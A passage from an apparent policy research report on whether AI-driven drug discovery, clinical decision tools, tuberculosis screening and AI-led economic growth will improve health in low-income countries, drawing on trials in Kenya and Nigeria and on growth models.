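Lower costs also make drugs for rich markets more profitable, so they don't by themselves change how firms divide their efforts. So far, companies have used AI mainly for diseases with large markets. About half of the studies of AI-discovered drugs are on cancer, and *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* names neurology as the other main area of investment. The most advanced candidates on AIAIAI.FYI's tracker are for psoriasis, lung fibrosis and severe asthma. Takeda, which now owns the psoriasis candidate, zasocitinib, has estimated that its peak sales could reach $6 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*.

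Investors are putting large sums into similar work. *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November 2026. That is more than the $4.17 billion that all funders spent on neglected-disease research in 2023, although Isomorphic can spread the money over several years. Isomorphic's own programmes include cancer and immunology. Pathos AI raised $237 million for cancer drugs in October.

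Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes, which came with its purchase of a one-person company, are for muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited diseases. These diseases are rare, but health insurers in rich countries pay very high prices for treatments.

The focus on cancer reflects the available data as well as profit. *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes it largely to the wealth of data on kinases, a family of proteins that many cancer drugs block. But earlier commercial research produced many of those data, so the two influences are hard to separate. Rethink Priorities expects AI drug discovery to keep favouring commercial diseases unless push or pull funding redirects it.

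Drug developers can also abandon treatments for infections that are common in rich countries. In May 2025, Recursion, one of the largest AI drug companies, stopped developing a treatment for *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often spreads in hospitals. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) describes the decision as part of wider cuts to the company's portfolio. Recursion dropped two drugs for non-infectious conditions at the same time, so a weak market for antibiotics may not have been the reason.

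### AI projects on neglected diseases

Nonprofits, charities and public funders fund or carry out much of the AI work on neglected diseases. One of the broadest projects is Drug Design for Global Health, or dd4gh, an online platform that opened in March 2026. Medicines for Malaria Venture, a nonprofit, built it with the software company deepmirror and partial funding from the Gates Foundation, according to MESA's *Drug Design for Global Health* (2026). Scientists working on malaria, tuberculosis and neglected tropical diseases can use it to design molecules and predict which ones are worth making.

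EMJ's *AI Drug Discovery Platform Launched to Tackle Global Diseases* reports that eligible researchers anywhere can use the platform for free. It is for non-commercial research, and users do not have to share their data with one another. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, more than 40 scientists met in Geneva to help adapt the platform before its launch, and the developers planned a second workshop in Accra for researchers based in Africa. Devex's *3 ways AI can support drug innovation and global research equity* mentions Atwau Pius, a researcher at a malaria centre in Bamako, Mali, as someone the platform should help. A scientist who can rule out poor compounds on a computer has fewer to make and test. But the platform is too new to have produced an approved drug.

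An earlier project suggests that such tools can work without expensive equipment. In 2023, Gemma Turon and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* how they set up AI models at H3D, a drug discovery centre at the University of Cape Town that previously had no such capability. They trained 15 models on a decade of the centre's own experiments. The models need little computing power and predict, for example, whether a compound will act against malaria or tuberculosis and whether it might harm the heart.

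The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), which helped develop acoziborole, has worked with AI companies on parasitic diseases. In 2021 it tried AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, on a problem that standard laboratory methods had failed to solve. DNDi describes the result as a breakthrough that could speed up the development of a treatment for leishmaniasis, but doesn't estimate how much time it might save. DNDi's *Nobel prize for chemistry awarded to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper* (2024) says its teams and partners have also used AlphaFold in research on Chagas disease.

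Chagas disease affects six to seven million people, and about 30% of them develop life-threatening complications. Atomwise, an AI company, agreed to search for molecules that might block three proteins in the parasite that causes the disease, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *DNDi, Atomwise collaborate to advance drug development using AI for neglected diseases*. Scientists at the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) had chosen the proteins because they were promising but difficult targets. The work was part of Atomwise's own awards programme for researchers, so a company can contribute to neglected diseases when its share of the work is cheap.

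The most striking laboratory results have been in antibiotics. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *Cell* that they had trained a model on about 2,300 compounds and used it to search for new antibiotics. The model picked out halicin, which others had studied for diabetes. Halicin killed many kinds of resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cleared infections in mice. In 2025, researchers at MIT used AI to design new molecules. Two worked in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other against drug-resistant staphylococcus. Public agencies and charities provided much of the funding for both studies.

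More recently, researchers used AI to screen thousands of drug molecules and found several that act against *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a major cause of pneumonia, according to pharmaphorum's *AI spots drugs that may be repurposed for priority pathogen* (2026). Finding a new use for an existing drug can save years of safety testing. But if the drug's patent has expired, no company has much reason to pay for the trial that would prove it works.

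### The data gap

AI may also be less useful for neglected diseases because there is less data to train it on. A model that predicts whether a compound will kill a parasite needs results from tests of other compounds, including ones that failed. Malaria has fairly good data. In 2010, GSK published the structures of more than 13,000 compounds that slowed the growth of the malaria parasite, after testing nearly two million. Medicines for Malaria Venture's datasets helped train dd4gh. Researchers have tested far fewer compounds against many of the less studied parasites and fungi.

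Patient data are scarce too. Insilico found the target for rentosertib by using AI to analyse tissue from people with lung fibrosis, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. Few research hospitals hold comparable samples from people with sleeping sickness or Chagas disease.

If AI is better at chemistry than at understanding disease, as Santoro argues, infections may be among the problems that suit it best. Its weakness may matter less for them than for diseases such as Alzheimer's, because killing the pathogen often cures the patient, and scientists can test in a laboratory dish whether a compound kills it. In Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, drugs against infections succeed in Phase II about 50% of the time, compared with 27% for cancer drugs. Some infections are harder to treat, however. The bacteria that cause tuberculosis, for example, can lie dormant for years, and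 drugs barely affect them in that state.

Some of the most powerful models are free, which is the main reply to worries about data. A laboratory in Bamako can look up AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, including those of many parasites, as easily as a drug company in Boston can. Boltz, a company that grew out of MIT, publishes open-source models of how molecules interact. Dogum reports that Boltz raised $110 million in November 2026. Isomorphic, by contrast, uses its newest drug-design system for its own programmes and those of its partners, so researchers working on neglected diseases may not always have the best tools.

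A free model can also work less well for neglected diseases. AlphaFold makes better predictions when it can compare a protein with many related ones from other species. In 2021, Richard Wheeler, a parasitologist at Oxford, reported in *PLOS ONE* that its predictions were less reliable for the parasites that cause Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, because the databases it used contained too few sequences from that branch of life. The predictions improved significantly when he added more sequences from related species. He did not need any new experiments, because other scientists had already made those sequences public.

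## Do AI health tools reach poor patients on their own?

Software that advises nurses should be easier to bring to poor countries than new drugs, because companies have already built the underlying models for richer customers. If expected profit can bring any of AI's health benefits to poor populations, it is most likely to bring this software.

### How fast AI is spreading

The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40 and the internet 20, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). AI seems to be spreading much faster. When OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of the traffic came from the United States. Within six months, middle-income countries accounted for half of it.

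This comparison makes AI's reach look better than it is. The older figures measure how long lower-income countries took to adopt a technology widely, whereas visits to a website show only that some people tried it. Middle-income countries also have about three-quarters of the world's population, so half of the traffic was less than their share of people. By mid-2025 they supplied a little over 40% of the traffic, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

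Very few people in low-income countries use ChatGPT. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, estimate that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used it in 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online. Together, these estimates imply that roughly one person in 500 in low-income countries used ChatGPT.

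Use has grown since then, but the gap has not closed. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people in the "Global North" used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in the "Global South". Microsoft says adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). Relative to each group's starting level, adoption grew 11% in the North and 9% in the South, so the South is falling behind slowly. Use also varies widely within the South. South Africa, a middle-income country, reached 23.1%, according to IT-Online, while an earlier Microsoft report put some of the least developed countries below 10%.

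### The mobile phone precedent

Amodei cites the mobile phone as a technology that markets spread without philanthropy. Sub-Saharan Africa had fewer than two mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and about 45 in 2010, though some people held more than one. Governments let private companies compete, and the companies sold prepaid credit in small amounts, so customers needed neither a bank account nor a steady income. Mo Ibrahim founded Celtel in 1998 to serve African countries, and it sold for $3.4 billion in 2005.

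Even mobile phones would not clearly pass the ten-year test. Americans could buy one in 1983, but 17 years later almost nobody in sub-Saharan Africa had one. Phones do much better if the ten years start around 2000, when about half of people in rich countries had a subscription. AI has an advantage because many of the phones and networks it needs are already there. But the World Bank reports that far more adults in low-income countries own a basic phone than a smartphone, so a tool that needs a smartphone app will miss many of them.

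Customers can also judge phone service more easily than medical advice. A caller knows at once whether a call has gone through, and will pay for the next one if it has. But patients often can't tell whether a diagnosis was right, because most fevers and coughs get better anyway. A company can therefore succeed by selling advice that patients like, whether or not it makes them healthier.

### From using AI to better health

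A chatbot that can identify a medical condition on its own may not help a person do so. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of about 1,300 people in the United Kingdom, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given written descriptions of medical problems. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* cites the study in advising patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care.

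Health workers might make better use of AI, because they know which details matter. Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and one year of supervised practice, see most of the patients. Penda built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

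Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly chosen about half of its clinicians to use the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, looked for errors in the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. The reductions that Korom and colleagues report imply these error rates:

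| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history and examination | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% |

Penda had to do more than install the software. In the first month, clinicians often ignored red warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and it told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. After that, treatment errors were 13% lower with the tool than without it.

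OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and the physicians on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. It is also unclear whether patients benefited. When Penda called them eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

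Later that year, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) addressed the question with a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled about 9,700 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included deaths and symptoms that had not cleared up.

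Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with AI. This result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that the tool made patients healthier. A large benefit is unlikely, because at best AI Consult prevented about 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

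Failures were rare because most people who visit a clinic recover. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Penda's clinics also have regular audits and peer review, so AI might help more where care is worse. GPT-4o is old by late 2026 standards, and a newer model might give better advice.

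The clinicians with AI did write better notes. Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. But an experiment in Nigeria gives a reason to doubt that better notes will eventually lead to better health.

### Better notes or better care?

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from an AI model and revised the plan. A physician then saw the same patient, provided the actual treatment and compared the worker's two plans without being told which one had used AI.

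After 95% of visits, the health workers said the AI had helped them give better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians saw little difference. In their view, AI did not reduce the share of plans that missed a diagnosis, which was about 43%. The share with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while the number of tests with little clinical use rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

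Academic physicians then read the notes for 59 of the patients without meeting them. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and AI lowered that share by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had seen these patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could have been due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have been better at judging long-term risks, or that the treating physicians knew more about what would help each patient. If the treating physicians were right, studies that rely on notes, including much of the work at Penda, may overstate how much AI improves care.

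Most malaria tests had been coming back negative, and with AI the health workers ordered fewer of them and more tests for anaemia and urinary infections. But independent laboratory tests showed that they missed almost as many infections and cases of anaemia as before.

Part of the problem was that the AI could only respond to what the health worker had noticed and written down. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The workers followed about a third of its recommendations and were little better than chance at picking the useful ones. A stronger model could give better advice, but it still wouldn't have information about symptoms that nobody had asked about.

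AI tools look much better when researchers test their answers to questions than when they test patient care. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026), Rutunda and colleagues collected more than 5,000 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. AI models generally gave better answers than local clinicians, at far lower cost, according to a summary by CHW Central (2026). A randomised trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also measured diagnostic reasoning rather than patient outcomes.

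AI built for a narrower task may be easier to use well. The World Bank describes a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities in which mothers with access to PROMPTS, a text-message service, learned more about their health and sought care more often. In Bangladesh, AI that analyses eye images increased the number of patients screened each day for a complication of diabetes by nearly 40%. Both results are closer to better health than a well-written note is, but neither measures health itself.

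### Who would buy it?

In the Kenyan trial, the computing for AI Consult cost about four cents per patient. At that price, a billion consultations would cost $40 million. This excludes the cost of building the tool, maintaining the electronic records it relies on and coaching staff, but it is still very low for something that might prevent even a few treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

A clinic may have no reason to buy an AI tool even if the price is low. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, nearly four times the computing cost. But that saving goes to patients and their insurers, and a clinic with its own pharmacy, as Penda's clinics have, would lose the same amount in sales.

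Patients may not reward better prescribing either. In the earlier Penda study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received at least one inappropriate medicine. Korom and colleagues looked for this pattern only after the study, so it is weak evidence. But it fits the Indian experiment on oral rehydration salts, in which providers' beliefs about what patients wanted influenced prescribing more than profit did.

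Penda chose to build the tool anyway, which shows that some private clinics will invest in quality. But Penda is a social enterprise that has spent years improving care, so it may not be typical. Insurers and governments have a stronger financial reason to buy such tools, because they pay for wasted medicines and for treating people whose illness a clinic missed. But in low-income countries, few people have insurance and health ministries have little to spend.

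### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis screening is the most established use of health AI in some very poor places. A health worker takes a chest X-ray, often with a portable machine, and software scores how strongly the image suggests the disease. People who score above a chosen threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test to confirm or rule out infection. A 2021 WHO recommendation allows programmes to use such software in place of a human reader when screening people aged 15 or older.

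In *The Lancet Digital Health* the same year, Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues published one of the largest tests of its accuracy. They ran five commercial programs on X-rays from nearly 24,000 people at screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the local radiologists who read the same images. The best two were CAD4TB, from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, and qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai. Both could detect 90% of tuberculosis cases while clearing more than 70% of people who did not have the disease. All five programs were less accurate for older people and people who had had tuberculosis before.

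That accuracy is enough to save a lot of money. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. Software that catches 90% of cases and clears 70% of healthy people will flag 90 people with the disease and 2,970 without it. At about $8 for each sputum test, testing those 3,060 people costs around $24,000, compared with $80,000 for testing everyone. However, the software misses ten cases, and the programme also has to pay for the X-rays.

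Faster detection can also lead to faster treatment. Peter MacPherson and colleagues ran a randomised trial at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, published in *PLOS Medicine* in 2021. Patients with a cough who had an HIV test and an X-ray read by computer began tuberculosis treatment after a median of one day, compared with 11 days under usual care. Few patients had tuberculosis, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

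The shortage of radiologists helped AI-based tuberculosis screening spread. In Chad, where more than a million Sudanese refugees live, the Global Fund and the government have taken it into the camps. Peter Sands, who heads the fund, said the screening wasn't replacing radiologists because there weren't any. He estimates that the fund has invested about $170 million in AI-based tuberculosis screening over four years, including mobile devices (Jerving, 2026, *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*).

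Refugees could not have paid for this screening themselves. Even people with some money have less reason to pay for it than society does, because finding a case early also protects everyone the patient might have infected. Acemoglu's argument that companies neglect products which benefit people other than the buyer applies strongly here.

Markets still played an important part, because private companies developed the software. Some also sell chest X-ray tools to hospitals in rich countries, where doctors use them to look for signs of lung cancer, so the companies could spread their costs over several diseases and many customers. Expected profit alone did not bring tuberculosis screening to poor people, but the case shows that companies will build and sell suitable tools once public money is available to buy them.

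### Languages and local conditions

AI models learn mostly from text, and English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In 2023 Yiqiao Jin and colleagues put health questions to AI models in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The English answers were more often correct and more consistent than those in the other three languages. Newer models have improved, and in the Rwandan study performance fell only slightly when researchers used the local language.

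Rwanda's main language, Kinyarwanda, has more than ten million speakers and an active local technology industry. AI may do worse in smaller languages, and it can handle spoken questions less well than written ones. Language also seems to affect whether people use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text, even after allowing for income and internet access.

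The commercial reason to fix this depends on how many people speak the language and how much they can spend. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so companies can expect a large market even if each speaker spends little. A language with two million poor speakers offers almost no revenue. However, developers can now adapt a model that is free to download instead of building one from scratch. Lelapa AI, an African company, has also trained its own small model in five African languages.

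Medical tools can also fail for reasons other than language. The World Bank describes a British model for assessing suspected COVID-19 patients that was much less accurate on data from Viet Nam. Another system, which screens for eye damage from diabetes, rejected more than 20% of the pictures nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. As with the modified maize, someone has to pay for a version that suits local conditions.

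### Power, medicines and liability

AI Consult needs a computer, electronic records and an internet connection fast enough to return an answer within seconds. Many clinics have none of these. In 2023 the WHO and its partners estimated that about one in seven health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had no electricity, and only about half had a reliable supply. Smaller AI models that run offline on a phone or laptop can help, and some tuberculosis software also works without a connection. But these tools still need charged batteries and someone to replace broken devices.

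A correct diagnosis also doesn't always lead to treatment. In the Penda trial, clinicians with AI newly diagnosed 132 adults with high blood pressure, of whom only 23 started treatment. Clinicians without AI diagnosed 153, of whom 36 started treatment. In both groups, clinicians flagged about half of all adults as at risk of diabetes but tested only 5% to 6% of those they flagged. Some patients may have gone untreated for good reason, since doctors often want a second blood pressure reading before prescribing pills that a patient may take for life. But AI did not increase the number of people who got treatment. Penda's clinics had laboratories and pharmacies on site, and a rural clinic with no medicines in stock would probably do worse.

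It is also unclear who is responsible when AI contributes to a mistake. An injured patient might blame the clinician, the clinic, the company that built the tool or the developer of the underlying model. AI Consult leaves every decision to the clinician, who therefore probably bears most of the legal responsibility. This may put clinicians in a difficult position. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial judged 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so clinicians should not follow every alert. But each alert they ignore leaves a record that a lawyer could use, and clinicians ignored the advice in 23% of cases.

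Fear of lawsuits may keep a company out of a small country where it expects little revenue. The same company may enter more readily where courts are weak, but patients then suffer the consequences of its mistakes. The World Bank advises developing countries to begin with voluntary industry standards and use existing laws against unsafe systems. This would make entry easier for companies, but it relies on regulators and courts that may have little experience with medical software. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active".

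### Is technology the wrong place to start?

Some critics think these difficulties show that health programmes should start with something other than AI. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who spent years developing technology for poor communities in India, argues that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions people already have but cannot make up for those they lack. In an example the World Bank gives from outside health, small business owners in Kenya received an AI adviser through WhatsApp, and only those whose businesses were already doing well benefited.

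Money for AI could instead buy things with stronger evidence behind them. In a large randomised trial in Nigeria, cited by Abaluck and colleagues, Edward Okeke found that sending one additional doctor to a public clinic significantly improved care and patients' health. No trial of an AI adviser in an African clinic has yet shown a comparable gain. Sands is enthusiastic about AI, but he complains that people are "running around with a whole lot of hammers looking for nails" and says many clinics still need electricity and internet connections.

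AI compares less badly with doctors once cost is included. A doctor's salary would pay for many AI consultations at four cents each, so AI could be the better purchase even if the benefit per patient is very small. More money also wouldn't quickly end the shortage of doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in rich countries, and training more takes years.

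Improving the quality of care may sometimes deserve priority over expanding access. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of the deaths health care could have prevented in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. Better decisions about their care might have saved some of them. AI advice is meant to improve those decisions, although the trials have not yet shown that it works.

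Gates and Sands go further and argue that poorer countries may adopt AI in health care faster than rich ones. They reason that the need is greater there, many governments are keen, and fewer professionals will resist a tool that threatens their jobs. They add that countries with few computer systems can build AI in from the start rather than fit it around old ones. The example of Chad's refugee camps supports the point about resistance, since AI filled a job there that nobody held.

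Faster adoption still depends on someone preparing for it. The World Bank thinks AI could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but only if governments act quickly to improve electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions (*AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*, 2026). Sands's main example of what is possible is Rwanda, which has good internet coverage and a government that chose a few uses of AI to expand. As of June 2026, Rwanda was the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries that had published a national AI strategy.

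## Could AI-driven economic growth make intervention unnecessary?

Many of the obstacles described so far result from a lack of money. If AI made poor countries much richer, their people and governments could pay for medicines, electricity and new tools themselves, and companies would have a reason to serve them.

In the river fever example, a firm needs about $105 from each patient to cover its costs, and patients will pay at most 2% of a year's income. The cure becomes profitable once average income rises from $2,000 to $5,250. That would take about 33 years if income per person grew by 3% a year, but about five years at 20%. The firm could then proceed without a donor, though developing the cure would still take time.

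### Does higher income improve health?

Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found good evidence that higher incomes reduce child mortality. Their paper *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996) compared changes in income and child mortality across developing countries between 1960 and 1985. Healthier people may also earn more, so they looked for changes in income that had other causes, such as shifts in the prices of a country's exports. They estimated that 1% more income lowers infant and child mortality by 0.2% to 0.4% in the long run. Doubling a country's income would therefore reduce child mortality by 13% to 24%. They attributed more than half a million child deaths in 1990 to developing countries' poor economic performance in the 1980s.

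In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston compared life expectancy with national income. His graph, now known as the Preston curve, shows life expectancy rising steeply with income among poor countries and leveling off among rich ones. Extra income therefore seems to improve health most in the poorest countries. But Preston also found that the curve had moved upward between the 1930s and the 1960s, so people were living longer at the same level of income. He estimated that income growth explained only 10% to 25% of the rise in world life expectancy over that period.

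David Cutler, Angus Deaton and Adriana Lleras-Muney argue in *The Determinants of Mortality* (2006) that scientific knowledge and public health explain much of the decline in mortality that income doesn't explain. In China, for example, infant mortality fell fastest before economic growth took off around 1980. These explanations partly overlap with income, because a richer government can afford more clean water and vaccines. But the government still has to choose to buy them, and someone must first have invented the vaccines.

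### How long would it take?

Low-income countries spent about $45 per person on health in 2021, lower-middle-income countries about $146, and upper-middle-income countries about $531, according to the WHO. The table shows how long low-income countries would take to reach the two higher levels if health spending grew in line with income. It also gives an estimate of how many young children would die before spending reached $146, in a group of countries where a million die each year at the start. The estimate uses the middle of Pritchett and Summers's range and ignores new medicines and changes in the number of births.

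| Yearly growth per person | Time to double | Time to reach $146 | Time to reach $531 | Child deaths before reaching $146 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 40 years | 83 years | 34 million |
| 10% | 7 years | 12 years | 26 years | 10 million |
| 20% | 4 years | 6 years | 14 years | 5 million |

Even the 3% growth rate in the table is optimistic by recent standards. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2024, according to World Bank figures cited in *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026). Donors provided roughly 30% of low-income countries' health spending in 2021. If aid stayed flat while the countries' own spending grew by 3% a year, total health spending would take 49 years to reach $146, instead of 40.

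Higher income alone would not prevent most of the deaths either. By the time spending reached $146, child mortality would have fallen by only about 30%, leaving 700,000 deaths a year in this example. Middle-income countries have often done better, partly because they also adopted vaccines and other measures that do not depend on income alone.

### Would AI bring that much growth?

The 20% annual growth in the table comes from Amodei, who calls it a "dream scenario" for the developing world. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI, and half from the spread of technologies developed faster with AI. He cites East Asia as a precedent, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. His scenario doubles that rate for a much larger group of countries, and he says it would not happen by default.

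Amodei expects such growth to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current output per person in 5 to 10 years. That looks slightly too fast even on his own assumptions. Starting from about $2,000 a person, the region would need roughly ten years to reach China's $13,000 if its population did not grow, and about twelve if it grew by 2.5% a year.

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) explains how AI could instead make some countries poorer. Developing countries mostly compete in world trade on cheap labour and natural resources. If a robot in Germany can sew a shirt for less than a worker in Ethiopia, the Ethiopian factory must cut wages or close. Whether a new technology raises or lowers wages depends on whether employers want more or fewer workers at the old wage.

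Raw materials could lose value in a similar way. In a simple model by Korinek and Stiglitz, rich countries combine skilled labour with imported resources, and the exporters earn a fixed share of world output. Suppose AI helped factories use fewer resources, and that share fell from 20% to 12%. World output would have to grow by two-thirds for the exporters to earn as much as before.

Technological progress produces enough extra output to make everyone better off, but that doesn't ensure everyone gains. Within a country, the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens.

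Their concern about labour has more support so far than their concern about resources. They expected AI to reduce demand for energy and raw materials on balance, but the AI boom has greatly increased demand for electricity and certain minerals. Rethink Priorities warns that mineral wealth may not help ordinary people much, citing the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which dominates the world's cobalt supply but is still among the poorest countries. It also notes that manufacturing for export has been the most reliable way for poor countries to become rich, and that automation threatens this path.

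The World Bank is more hopeful about jobs. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could also make workers meaningfully more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries.

The balance may not be so favourable, for several reasons. People without internet access hold about 15% of the jobs that AI could assist, according to figures reported by Human Resources Online. The ILO, the UN labour agency, which worked on the underlying research with the World Bank, warns that disruption may arrive before the productivity gains. The jobs at risk also contribute disproportionately to economic growth. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and information technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19%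 of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. Finally, the estimates cover only generative AI, which mostly does office work. Capable robots would threaten many more jobs in factories and on farms.

The World Bank's growth projections are also far below Amodei's dream scenario. In its most optimistic case for the 2020s, AI raises developing countries' potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 4.1% to 4.9% a year. Their output would double in about 14 years instead of 17. This faster growth would be valuable, but still too slow to replace health programmes soon. In the same case, growth in advanced economies rises from 1.2% to 3.6%, an increase three times as large as in developing countries.

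### How a delay becomes an income gap

Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries, has modelled what would happen if AI transformed rich economies first. He explains the idea with a bicycle race in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). Two riders thirty seconds apart stay the same distance apart on flat ground. When they reach a downhill stretch, they are still thirty seconds apart, but the distance between them grows because the leader speeds up first.

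The model has two main assumptions: AI raises growth in the most advanced economies for a period, and poorer countries receive exactly the same boost after a fixed delay. The delay arises because companies replace workers with machines only when it saves money. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to run. A company would save $15,000 by using it to replace a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but would lose $48,000 by using it to replace a worker in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. Poorer countries must wait for machines to become cheaper, and they may also face higher interest rates and unreliable power.

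To find the cost of the delay, Latham-Proença compares a poor country with the same country if it had received the boost immediately. Once the boost has fully arrived on both paths, the ratio between the two incomes is

e^(B·D)

where B is the addition to yearly growth and D is the delay in years. In his central scenario, growth in advanced economies climbs from 2% to 18% over 15 years, so B is 0.16, and D is 10. The ratio is e^1.6, or about 5. After 25 years, the delay has left the poor country with a fifth of the income it could have had.

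With these settings, average income in developing countries outside China would still rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years, compared with about $108,000 without the delay. But in the first ten years, incomes in developing countries would grow by only about 28%, while those in advanced economies would grow by about 70%. Companies would then have even more reason than today to develop products for rich patients.

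The size of the gap depends heavily on how much AI accelerates growth. Latham-Proença took the 18% from a simulation of a fully automated economy and does not present it as a forecast. If AI automated only half of the work that people now do, growth in his model would be 7.7%, a boost of 5.7 percentage points. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. The table shows how many times richer a country would eventually be without the delay.

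| Boost to yearly growth | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 5.7 points | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 16 points | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

If AI boosts growth only slightly, the delay hardly matters, but AI also doesn't make poor countries rich. The delay does the most harm in the scenarios where growth could eventually pay for a great deal of health care.

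### Is the delay really fixed?

The most important assumption to test is that poorer countries get the same boost after a set number of years. Latham-Proença bases his ten-year delay largely on work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries over about two centuries. The gap between fast and slow adopters was about six years for the internet and personal computers and eight years for mobile phones, but much longer for older technologies. AI chatbots have spread faster still, so ten years could be too pessimistic.

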